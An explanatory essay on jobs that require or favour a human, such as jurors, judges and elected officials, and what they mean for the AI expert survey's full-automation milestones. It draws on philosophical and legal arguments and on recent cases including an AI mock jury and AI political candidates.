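# Jobs that require or favour a human, and what they mean for AI automation milestones

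## The milestones and the jobs in question

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask about two distant milestones. At one, machines can do all the work that people now do, better and for less money. At the other, machines could take over every job. For most jobs, the two seem likely to arrive together. Once machines can do everything a warehouse picker does, for example, they could also replace warehouse pickers. But a few jobs, most clearly jury service, seem to need a human however good the machines get.

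Suppose a company builds a machine that judges evidence better than any juror. It remembers all the testimony, doesn't tire during a long trial, and is right more often than juries in cases where the truth later comes out. No court would seat it, because courts draw jurors from the public and a machine is not a member of the public. Jury service would count as automated if that means a machine can do the work (listening, remembering, weighing, deciding), but not if it means a machine can hold the post, which would stay with humans until somebody changed the rules. Both readings are sensible, so a forecaster who has to name the year in which all jobs become automatable needs to know which one the questioner means.

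### Tasks, occupations, feasibility and adoption

A task is a single piece of work, such as taking a table's order, carrying plates or noticing that a customer wants to pay. An occupation is a set of tasks that people recognise as one line of work, such as waiting tables. Machines usually take over work one task at a time. For example, a restaurant that puts a tablet on every table to take orders has automated one of a waiter's tasks, but it still employs waiters.

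Feasibility means that a machine could do the work, and adoption means that people actually use one for it. Adoption can lag far behind feasibility. For example, engineers knew how to build lifts that passengers could work with a button decades before most buildings stopped paying attendants to ride in them.

Machines can also take over an occupation without matching the quality of human work. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, imagines machines that replace every hairdresser while giving a slightly worse haircut at a very low price. So the number of people in an occupation can lead us to overestimate or underestimate what machines can do in it.

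The juror machine is harder to classify than the lift. The court's refusal may be ordinary non-adoption, like that of a building that keeps its attendant out of habit. Or the job may require something that no machine could supply, in which case automated jury service was never feasible. It matters a good deal which description is right, and the answer may differ from job to job.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

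The Expert Survey on Progress in AI defines both milestones explicitly. AI Impacts runs the survey among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 (21%) of the 1,634 researchers contacted for the first round responded. All had published at the 2015 meetings of two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The 2022 round went to authors at the same two conferences and drew 738 responses.

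For the 2023 survey, the organisers widened the pool to six publication venues and found email addresses for about 20,000 authors. They ran a pilot that paid one group and not another, then offered everyone $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2024 round collected answers from 1,580 researchers, which AI Impacts presents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

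The survey is useful for thinking about jobs that need a human because its wording has hardly changed in the decade that AI researchers have been answering it, and because the organisers tested that wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes trial respondents who said aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. Any oddities that remain in the definitions are therefore not slips from a single hurried draft.

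The organisers asked different people about each milestone, so no respondent had to reconcile the two forecasts. In 2023 they assigned respondents at random, and 1,714 gave forecasts for the milestone about tasks and 774 for the one about occupations.

Within each group, the organisers also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until the milestone reached each one, while the other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probabilities. Both forms gave three points per person, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, which spreads the probability of an event over future time) to each person's points, then averaged the curves into a single forecast.

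The lead-up to the two questions also differed. Only respondents who forecast the task milestone read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Respondents who forecast the occupation milestone first considered four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and finally gave a date for all occupations together.

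Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. This limitation hardly matters for a question about folding laundry, but it matters more for jobs that require or favour a human than for most subjects. Whether a court or a congregation would ever accept a machine in such a job is almost entirely a non-technical question, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of it.

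### The two definitions

The task milestone is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In the wording that respondents saw, it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" rules out a machine that needs a person beside it to catch its mistakes. "More cheaply" rules out a system that matches a human at a cost of ten billion dollars a year, an example AI Impacts uses when discussing what "human-level" should mean. "Every" means that the milestone is not met if there is even one task that machines can't do better and more cheaply.

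After the definition, respondents are told to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member", and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The organisers define the occupation milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), in two steps. An occupation becomes "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The same two instructions apply at this step, with "occupations" in place of "tasks" and the same jury example. Full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The organisers explain that, whichever occupation one picks, "machines could be built to carry out the task" and would beat people on both quality and cost.

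The sentence about juries is an exclusion clause, an instruction to respondents to set aside work, or aspects of work, in which being human matters in itself. It has been there from the start, with the same wording in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the definitions that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reproduce for 2023. The 2017 paper on the first round omits it from both definitions. A reader who knows the milestones only from that paper would therefore think "every task" and "all occupations" had no exceptions, although the respondents saw the clause.

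The organisers define feasibility more precisely in the survey's questions about single tasks, such as assembling a LEGO set. In those questions, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year, even if no lab would choose to. The questions on HLMI and FAOL include only the four-word instruction.

Jurors and priests would hardly matter if the milestones were less strict. Grace and colleagues adapted their definition of HLMI from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under that definition, a few professions could stay human forever without delaying the milestone. In 2016, Grace and colleagues wanted a stricter standard and changed "most" to "every", so a single job that stayed human could in principle delay the milestone unless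 the definition excluded it.

### Why one milestone seems to bring the other

One can argue that HLMI brings full automation of labor (FAOL) with it. If HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines can do everything that any occupation involves. All occupations are therefore fully automatable, which is what FAOL means.

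If the argument works, reaching HLMI entails reaching FAOL. Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar" in 2017, and they explain why in the later article. An occupation might be one complex task, a set of tasks, or something closely connected with a task, and on any of these readings HLMI should mean that FAOL has already happened or is near. The definition of FAOL leans towards the first reading, since it uses "the task" to mean a whole occupation, and on that reading the entailment is immediate. Respondents have nonetheless put FAOL much later than HLMI in every round from 2016 to 2023.

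Jobs that need a human look like counterexamples to the argument above. A juror listens to witnesses, remembers what they said, judges who is lying, argues with the other jurors, and votes. The imagined machine is better at each of these tasks, so the argument implies that machines can do the job of a juror, yet no machine can be one. Either the list of tasks is incomplete, because being an eligible person is part of what a juror contributes, or an occupation is more than the tasks in it. The same could be true of any job that people would not regard as done, or would not accept, unless a human did it. Since FAOL covers all occupations, one genuine counterexample would be enough to refute the argument.

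### The candidate jobs

The jobs that might play this role are a mixed collection.

- Jurors are the survey's own example. Jury service is a civic duty more than a career, but people do the work and courts accept only people for it.
- Elected officials hold posts for which only a person can stand, and many voters would want a person to hold responsible even if a machine governed better.
- Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals do a great deal of work that could in principle pass to machines. The licence, though, belongs to a human being, and some acts are lawful only for someone who has one.
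- Athletes compete in front of people who came to see what a human body can do. Motorcycles have been faster than sprinters for more than a century and have not put any sprinter out of work.
- Musicians, actors and other performers have lived alongside cheap and excellent recordings for generations, and audiences still buy tickets to see them in person.
- Clergy perform rites that, in many traditions, count only if an ordained person performs them.
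- Nurses, home carers and childminders do physical and practical work that a capable enough robot might do just as well, but the patient or the parent may still want a person.
- Waiters are a milder case of the same thing. AI Impacts considers a world in which machines fall short of replacing waiters only because a small number of customers prefer human ones. It concludes that this would make little difference to anything, and that a definition of human-level AI should not turn on it.

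These are mostly not the jobs that AI researchers suggest will be automated last. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint on the 2023 round, sorted respondents' suggestions for the last automatable occupation by the categories of O*NET, a database of occupations in the United States. Computing and mathematical jobs came first with 91 suggestions, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Those five groups include doctors, nurses, athletes and performers, but not lawyers, clergy, home carers or waiters.

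Most of the suggestions look like guesses about which work is hardest, with the respondents' own line of work at the top. That is roughly what one would expect, since the question came with a reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption. Someone who followed it might never have thought of a priest, whose job a machine may be unable to do for reasons that have little to do with how difficult the work is.

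## Four reasons a job may need a human

Even when a machine could do the work well, any of four things may keep a human in the job.

- A legal requirement is a rule under which only a human may hold the post or perform the act. Where only a registered doctor may sign a death certificate, for example, a machine can't sign one, however reliably it identifies causes of death.
- A constitutive requirement means that a human performer is part of what the service is, so a machine's version is a different service. Some hospitals employ peer supporters, people who have recovered from an illness and now help other patients through it. A machine might give the same advice, but it could not be a peer supporter, because it has never been ill.
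- A preference for a human is a customer's willingness to give up price or quality to be served by a person. A diner who pays extra to eat at a restaurant with waiters has one.
- A moral objection is the belief that a machine ought not to do the work, however well it would do it. Many people hold this belief about weapons that choose whom to kill.

Several of these reasons can apply to one job. A court may keep its human judge because a statute requires one, because defendants want one, and because the public thinks it is wrong for a machine to send anyone to prison. If the statute were repealed, the other two reasons would remain.

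### Process and outcome

Preferences and moral objections are central to the work of Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London. In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025), he asks what paid work would be left if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. His answer depends on distinguishing the outcome of a task from the process that leads to it. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling, which is an outcome, but they also admire the fact that a person painted it. They could not admire a machine-made ceiling for that reason, even if it were equally beautiful.

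Susskind uses the term "preference limits" for cases where people simply prefer the human process, and gives three sorts of reason for this. Some are aesthetic, as when a customer wants a hand-tailored suit. Others concern achievement. People enjoy watching someone excel by human standards, which is why chess kept its audience after computers became unbeatable. The rest concern empathy. A dying person may want another person to feel their suffering as well as make them comfortable.

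His "moral limits" cover cases where people believe a human ought to do the task, such as passing a serious criminal sentence. He finds several grounds for this belief. One is the Kantian view that only rational creatures have a capacity for moral judgment, which a machine could copy but not possess. Another is that only a human can bear responsibility for the result. A third is solidarity between the person judging and the person being judged.

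Susskind admits that it can be hard to tell a preference from a moral belief. It helps to ask what someone thinks about other people's choices. A patient who merely prefers human doctors won't mind if the next patient picks the machine, but someone with a moral objection to machine judges won't want them trying anyone's case.

### Solidarity and the human judge

Susskind takes the idea of solidarity from the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas. In his public lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tasioulas asks whether people have a right to have humans make certain decisions about them. Such a right might let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human afterwards. In its strongest form, it would forbid the automated decision even if the person concerned was happy with it.

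Tasioulas's main example is a machine that replaces a judge. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept one if a panel of expert lawyers found its judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas supposes that a machine eventually passes this test and argues that it would still lack explainability, answerability and solidarity.

Explainability is the weakest of the three as a reason to insist on a human. Susskind points out that machines may come to explain themselves better than doctors, who often fall back on intuition when they have to justify a diagnosis. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the legal reasons must have actually produced the decision, not just offer a plausible explanation of it. He cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies well, but did so by looking for snow in the picture. A machine judge might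 likewise reach the right sentence for irrelevant reasons and then write a respectable justification. This is a serious worry about some machines, but Tasioulas allows that older, rule-based systems might avoid it, so it isn't a reason to require a human as such.

Answerability is a deeper reason to have a human judge. She can commit herself to upholding the law and to this particular decision, and she can stand behind it when the defendant challenges her. The people who build and install an AI judge are responsible too, but for the system in general, and Tasioulas thinks their relationship to the defendant is more distant than a judge's. He denies that AI can make such commitments, including the more general AI that some researchers expect. If he is wrong about that, this part of his argument fails.

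Solidarity arises because judge and defendant share a capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on them. The judge decides the case under the same law the defendant could have consulted before acting. Tasioulas calls this "reciprocity" in the earlier work and describes the jury as a way to extend it to citizens without legal training.

Tasioulas uses mercy as an example. Suppose a judge shortens a sentence because the defendant had an abusive childhood. She may be moved partly by the thought that she could have ended up on trial herself. A machine could impose the same shorter sentence, but Tasioulas argues that it would mean something different, since the machine doesn't share the human condition that makes the thought possible. This is harder to fix with engineering than a lack of explanations, because even a conscious machine that could make commitments would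 not have had a human childhood.

### Acts that depend on a rule

Susskind's scheme has no separate category for legal or constitutive requirements. Law can enforce a preference or a moral belief, but it can also outlast both, and it binds customers who would choose the machine. Constitutive requirements also differ from tastes. Susskind treats a race between human athletes as something people enjoy more than a race between robots, which is surely true, but that doesn't explain why a robot that joined the human race and crossed the line first would not have won it.

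An idea from the philosopher John Searle does explain it. In *Constitutive Rules* (2018), he distinguishes rules that regulate something people could do anyway from rules that make an activity possible. People could still drive without a rule about which side of the road to use, but without the rules of chess they could only push a carved piece of wood across a board, not move a king. Rules of the second kind typically have the form "x counts as y in context c". For example, moving a king one square counts as a legal move in a game of chess.

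A banknote buys things only because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls the banknote's function a status function, meaning one that something can perform only while people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A president's powers depend on collective acceptance in the same way, so a machine could match all of a president's abilities and still have none of those powers.

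Many official acts consist of little more than words. In an earlier paper, *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle calls an utterance a "declaration" if it brings about what it describes, as "you're fired" does. Apart from a few about language itself, declarations need an institution and a speaker with the right position in it. For example, saying "you're fired" dismisses an employee only if the speaker has the authority to dismiss them.

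A verdict is both a factual claim and a declaration. An umpire who calls a batter out is claiming that something happened on the field. He may be wrong, but the batter is out unless someone overturns the call. Similarly, a defendant whom a court finds guilty is legally guilty, even if he didn't do it. The imagined juror machine can make only the factual claim, and nothing it prints counts as a verdict, however accurate it is. A list of a juror's tasks that ends with weighing the evidence therefore omits giving the verdict, which is the one task that depends on who performs it.

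Searle's formula does not by itself require a human. Computers can play legal chess because the rules apply no matter who moves the pieces. A human is necessary only if the rule restricts the role to humans, and an institution that made such a rule can usually change it. The constitutive requirements for judges and jurors are among the easier ones to change, since a legislature could decide that a machine's output counts as a verdict. The requirement for peer supporters is harder to change because it is a history of illness, which no legislature could give a machine.

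They also don't have to come from legislation. Searle imagines a group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives, and so makes her its leader without any formal rule. She stops being the leader when the others stop treating her as one, and no law has to be repealed.

### Gaps in ability and comparative advantage

When people say a job needs a human because "robots lack empathy", as they often do, they can mean two things. Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Software can already tell a polite smile from real joy, and faked pain from genuine pain, in some cases better than people can. An employer who worries that a robot nurse won't notice a patient's fear is worried about a limit in machine ability, and machines are getting better at this.

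Customers sometimes dealt with an empathetic human only because there was no other way to get a task done. Susskind's examples include automated checkouts replacing friendly cashiers and software replacing conversations with accountants. Customers wanted to pay for their shopping and file their taxes, and weren't paying for empathy.

The affective side is harder to classify. Susskind sees no progress on it and expects none unless machines become conscious. But a patient who wants somebody to feel for them might be content with a conscious machine, if one ever existed. The patient prefers a human in the strict sense only if they would refuse that machine too.

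Comparative advantage is a different argument for why people would keep some work. Even if machines did all work better, using them for some tasks would take them away from more valuable ones.

### Three tests, and a judge passing sentence

Three questions help distinguish the four reasons from one another and from a gap in ability. The answers below assume that only one reason applies.

| What keeps the human in the job | Is anything lost if a machine secretly gives the same result? | Does repealing a statute remove the barrier? | Does the objection shrink as the machine improves? |
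|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Yes, legal validity | Yes | No |
| Constitutive requirement | Yes, the service itself | Not unless the statute alone defines the service | No |
| Preference for a human | Yes, though the customer may never notice | No | No, but satisfying it costs more |
| Moral objection | Yes, if the objection is sound | No | No, though large benefits may outweigh it |
| Gap in machine ability | No | No | Yes |

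Suppose a judge secretly lets a machine choose a sentence, then reads it out in court. The machine chose four years, as she would have done herself. Volokh would see little loss, since he regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and efficient results. Tasioulas would see a considerable loss, because the defendant believes a person weighed his case and nobody did. If the law required a human decision, the defendant's lawyers might also get the sentence overturned.

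The secrecy in this test is useful because it removes any distress at facing a machine, but it also introduces a lie. Anyone who would still object if the court announced the machine openly is objecting to more than the lie.

The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* describes reports of a similar arrangement already in use in Chinese courts, where an AI platform drafts judgments for a judge to review and sign. The platform had handled more than 15,000 cases by April 2025. A judge who signed whatever the machine produced might meet a legal requirement, but would not satisfy Tasioulas. He warns that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the final decision is formally theirs.

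The second test can be applied to the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* section, which prohibits making a sentencing decision without the involvement of a human decision-maker. If Virginia repealed this ban, a machine's output still wouldn't count as a sentence unless the legislature also gave the machine the power to sentence. Even then, people who think machine sentencing is wrong would still think so, and some defendants would still want a human to sentence them.

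The third test separates objections that sound alike. The objections that a machine might misjudge how dangerous a defendant is, or that it considers too little, both weaken as machines improve. Tasioulas criticises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for judging bail algorithms only by how well they predict who will flee or reoffend, when a judge also considers how serious the charge is, how strong the evidence is and how detention would affect the defendant's dependants. This criticism would not apply to a machine that took all of these into account.

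The objection that nobody is answerable for a sentence passed by a machine would still hold if the machine's predictions improved. Some offenders seem to feel this way. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that those she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more mistakes. Following that preference could become expensive, and it could also harm people. Tasioulas cites figures from the American asylum system, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. If a machine could remove that kind of disparity, keeping human judges would mostly harm the applicants assigned to harsh ones.

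### How long the limits might last

Susskind doubts that preferences for humans will last long. Tastes change, and few people have what economists call lexicographic preferences, under which no improvement in one thing can make up for any loss in another. Almost no patient, for example, would choose a human doctor who missed half of all cancers over a machine that missed none. People might even develop a taste for machine work. Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program could not compose like the great composers unless it had lived and suffered in the world. Susskind replies that listeners may come to prize a machine's music because it draws on the experience of all humanity, which no single composer could know.

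Susskind argues that if the theory behind a moral limit on automation gives any weight to outcomes, a large enough improvement in outcomes will outweigh the limit. Only a theory that rests entirely on process justifies the limit however much outcomes improve, and he suspects that even its supporters will find it hard to defend.

Tasioulas accepts that someone must weigh answerability and solidarity against better decisions, and that the value of solidarity may disappear if human judges decide badly enough. He also expects the right answer to vary with the kind of case. When critics object that real judges are often opaque and unaccountable, he replies that we can at least hope for better from a human, whereas it makes no sense to hope for solidarity from a machine. That is a reason to value human judges, but it's hard to see why it should outweigh any number of wrong decisions.

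Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, come closer to the pure view. They argue for keeping some judgments human even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense", and they hold that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Their argument builds on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, which ties the arrival of robot judges to the arrival of robot defendants. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, also objects to machines that accurately predict what a good judge would decide, because they work from correlations in legal texts and not from the rationale that a valid decision needs. His argument may therefore not cover a machine that worked in some other way.

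Someone who holds the pure view can reply to Susskind that larger benefits mean we give up more by keeping a principle, but don't show that the principle is false. Tasioulas gives a parallel in his criticism of utilitarianism. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, a simple sum of pleasures may favour the spectacle. Most people don't think that a bigger crowd would improve the case for it. Similarly, if a defendant has a right to a human judge, cheaper and faster trials for everyone else may be no reason to override that right.

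This reply works well if machines would only save money and time, but less well if they would prevent wrongful convictions, because an innocent defendant also has a right not to go to prison. If machines convicted far fewer innocent people, defenders of human judges would have to explain why the right to a human judge should come first. I know of no easy answer, and the pure view alone doesn't supply one.

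Tasioulas suggests a milder possibility, that people may have a right to live in a society where humans make enough of the important decisions, with each society largely free to choose which. A society would then have to reserve some work for humans, but not any particular occupation. For example, it could let machines sentence offenders if it kept enough other important decisions for people.

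## Jobs that the law reserves for humans

Tasioulas suggests that societies are free to choose which decisions to keep for people. Their laws already contain many such choices, most of them made long before a machine could have done the job. These rules take three forms, which differ in how much of the work a machine may do.

### Eligibility, licences and supervision

Eligibility rules, which set out who may hold a post, are usually written for natural persons (the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies and other legal entities). A rule that limits a post to citizens aged 18 or over excludes software, though the legislature that wrote it probably didn't have software in mind. Such rules often don't restrict how the holder does the work. For example, a senator could let a program write every speech and choose every vote.

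A licensing law makes it an offence to practise a profession without a licence. The penalty falls on the person or company offering the service, because a chatbot can't be fined. Unlicensed work is illegal but may otherwise be the same as licensed work. An unlicensed chatbot can still make a client feel better, whereas a verdict from a machine that isn't an eligible juror has no legal force. Machines may also do any work outside the legal definition of the profession, so the amount of work reserved for humans depends on how broadly the legislature defines it.

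A supervision rule lets a machine do nearly all the work as long as a human checks it, signs it or takes responsibility for it. The rule may not limit how much work one person can sign. If checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, one professional could do the job of ten. Jury service can't shrink this way, because a trial that requires twelve jurors needs twelve people however good the machines are.

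Human supervision is nominal when the supervisor would approve whatever the machine produced. How often the supervisor overrules the machine doesn't show whether this is the case, because a careful reviewer would also rarely overrule a very accurate machine. A better test would be to insert deliberate errors into the machine's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Someone with two minutes to review a hundred-page file will catch few of them, even if they are legally responsible for the result.

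Private arbitration is already close to this point. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, the chief technology officer of the American Arbitration Association describes a service the association has launched in which AI leads and a human reviews and validates its output. The article also reports that courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI. A human name on a decision may therefore not be enough if a court examines how the decision was made.

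### Jurors

US federal law lists the conditions for jury service in 28 U.S.C. § 1865. According to the text on FindLaw, a juror must be a US citizen, be at least 18 years old and have lived in the court's district for a year. Jurors must also be able to read, write, speak and understand English, and have no mental or physical infirmity that makes them incapable of satisfactory service. *Qualifications, Excuses, and Exemptions*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises the final condition as having no pending felony charge, and no felony conviction unless the person's civil rights have been restored.

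A good language model could meet several of the conditions for jury service in substance, since it reads English better than many jurors and has no criminal record. The citizenship, age and residence requirements exclude it, but they have little to do with how well anyone weighs evidence.

The law reserves for humans both the position of juror and the work of reaching a verdict. Judges tell jurors to decide on the evidence they hear in court and to consult nothing else, so a juror who asked a chatbot how to vote would be breaking the rules. Jury service is unusual in this respect, because a senator's votes are valid even if the senator privately lets a program make every decision.

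Nobody can try out an AI juror in a real trial, but the University of North Carolina School of Law tried the idea in a mock trial in October 2025. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, based the trial on a juvenile case he had defended through the school's legal clinic. The fictional defendant was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where 10% of the students were Black. The prosecution argued that he had assisted a robbery by his presence and where he stood. The defence replied that being there didn't prove he shared the robber's intent.

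Law students argued both sides live, while the organisers converted the testimony to text and gave it to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After several rounds of deliberation, all three voted to acquit. In the real case, the judge had convicted quickly and an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

The experiment shows that chatbots available in 2025 could already go through the steps of a juror's work, from following testimony to deliberating and voting. It can't establish that the chatbots corrected an injustice, because it covered a single case in which nobody can check what the real defendant intended. It also compared an AI jury with a human judge, so it gives no evidence about how human jurors would have voted.

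Kennedy built the event around four values that criminal justice is supposed to serve: accuracy, freedom from bias, efficiency and legitimacy. Better machines could plausibly do well on the first three. Legitimacy is harder, and two members of the post-trial panel gave reasons why.

Eisha Jain, another law professor, pointed out that jurors can refuse to convict even when the evidence supports guilt. This power, known as jury nullification, gives citizens a check on the government. She doubted that an AI would ever ask why a matter was a criminal case. Developers could presumably train a system to ask, but they would then decide how readily juries resist the government, a decision that nullification is meant to leave to citizens.

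The philosopher Matthew Kotzen argued that a system has to represent the world to apply a standard such as reasonable doubt, and it is unsettled whether a language model that predicts the next word believes or understands anything. More accurate verdicts would make this worry less pressing in practice, but they wouldn't answer it directly.

### Judging someone whose place you could take

The jury was also the main example when Brennan-Marquez and Henderson first argued that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, a property they call "role-reversibility".

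1. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment.
2. A machine is not open to it. No court can try a machine for robbery or send it to prison.
3. So when a machine judges a person, something that matters is missing, however good the machine's decisions are.

The obvious objection is that none of these steps involves the error rate. Suppose human judges convict five innocent defendants in every hundred and a machine convicts one. The argument still favours the human judges, and would favour them just as much if they convicted twenty. Someone who thinks courts exist to reach good decisions will find this hard to accept. Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* requires only that a machine judge's opinions be persuasive enough and that its makers protect it against hacking.

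Henderson and Brennan-Marquez accept that their argument doesn't depend on the error rate. They call role-reversibility a "deontic" reason for human judgment, meaning one based on what people owe each other rather than on results. They apply it only to certain spheres of judgment, so it gives no reason to keep a human in charge of, say, parking fines. Someone could also accept role-reversibility as one reason for human judgment and still choose the machine when the difference in errors is large enough.

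They also reply that counting errors leaves out mercy, which they regard as central to a humane legal system. They argue that a judge who could have been the defendant is more likely to be merciful. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February, justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules can't fully explain it. A machine could therefore reach the just result in every case without ever showing mercy.

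This reply is a better argument for having a human pass sentence than for having a human decide guilt. The innocent defendant in the objection needs an acquittal rather than mercy, and the machine is more likely to acquit him than a human is.

In 2023 the two professors held that mercy was impossible to automate even in principle, but the claim in the summary of the 2026 lecture is only that it will be "far harder to automate" than justice. If mercy is merely hard to automate, the argument from mercy weakens as machines improve, and it begins to look like an argument about what machines can't yet do well.

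In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) disputes the first step. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary while judges are human, but he thinks it matters because of the ends it serves, and AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, a judge who could one day face the same law has a motive not to stretch it against people she dislikes, but a machine with no dislikes might not need that motive. His separate objection to AI judges, made elsewhere, is about the reasons behind their decisions and is compatible with this argument.

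Equality can also be an argument for automated decisions. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the idea that people are free and equal when nobody dominates anyone. On this view, an official with discretion has power over the person in front of them, and an automated system that removes the discretion removes that power. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the power has only moved to the system's designers, who are further from the defendant than a judge is.

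Jury law fits the ideal of role-reversibility only loosely. A court can try a foreigner or a 17-year-old, but neither can be a juror. The federal rules also exclude people facing a felony charge, who are currently in the defendant's position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a general sense of "that could have been me" is enough, and that jurors can have this sense about a 17-year-old because they were once 17 themselves. But that would make the link between judge and defendant weaker than the word "reversible" suggests.

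### Candidates and ministers

Since 2024, two candidates and a prime minister have tried to put an AI into public office, but in each case a human held the legal power or would have held it.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 on a promise to let VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT, make the decisions. Nover reports in *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor* that Miller described his own role as VIC's "meat puppet". Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, urged the city to reject the application. According to Straight Arrow News' *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions*, Gray argued that only a qualified elector can run and that a qualified elector must be a real person.

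According to Wolfson (2024), in *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won't Be On Ballot*, the county clerk let the campaign continue but listed the candidate as Victor Miller. In its official statement, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, Laramie County denied that any AI candidate was running. Wyoming sometimes lets candidates appear on the ballot under the name they are generally known by, but the county found that Miller was not generally known as VIC.

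Miller lost. If he had won, he would have been mayor and could have ignored VIC from his first day in office. Voters would have had only his campaign promise to follow the chatbot's advice. The county objected only to the name on the ballot and didn't try to stop him from doing so.

Miller tried again in 2026, for the US Senate. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) describes his plan to give VIC his place in the Republican primary, and the lawsuit he brought after Gray refused. Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026) reports that Gray relied on the state's rules about ballot names, and that a federal court denied Miller a temporary restraining order. Miller then amended his complaint. Even if he had defeated those rules, VIC would still have been ineligible, because the US Constitution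 requires senators to be at least 30 years old and to have been citizens for nine years.

Steve Endacott, a British businessman, made a similar offer to voters in Brighton in the July 2024 general election. He campaigned as "AI Steve", an AI version of himself that residents could question and give policy ideas to, and he promised to vote in Parliament as they directed through it. He received 179 votes. Had he won, Endacott himself would have been the Member of Parliament, and his votes would have counted even if he broke his promise.

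In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister to help fight corruption in public spending. Fortune (2025) reports that opposition members of parliament suspected the government of using Diella to hide corruption. The article also quotes Diella's speech to parliament, which included the argument that the constitution refers to institutions that serve the people and doesn't mention chromosomes or flesh.

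The legal documents give Diella a smaller role than the announcement did. DW notes that Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members the president approved. The decree that appointed Rama made him responsible for "the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, as translated in Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The president's office replied that this provision gave the prime minister a specific function, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* Any power that comes with the title therefore belongs to Rama.

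Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike these provisions down. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or other law. The court rejected their request in October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's full announcement, which includes the broad principle that using a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

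The court published its full reasons in November. In the central passage, quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court reasoned that the virtual minister is a program and not a natural person with legal capacity, so the rules about who may become a minister don't apply to it. The judges described it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

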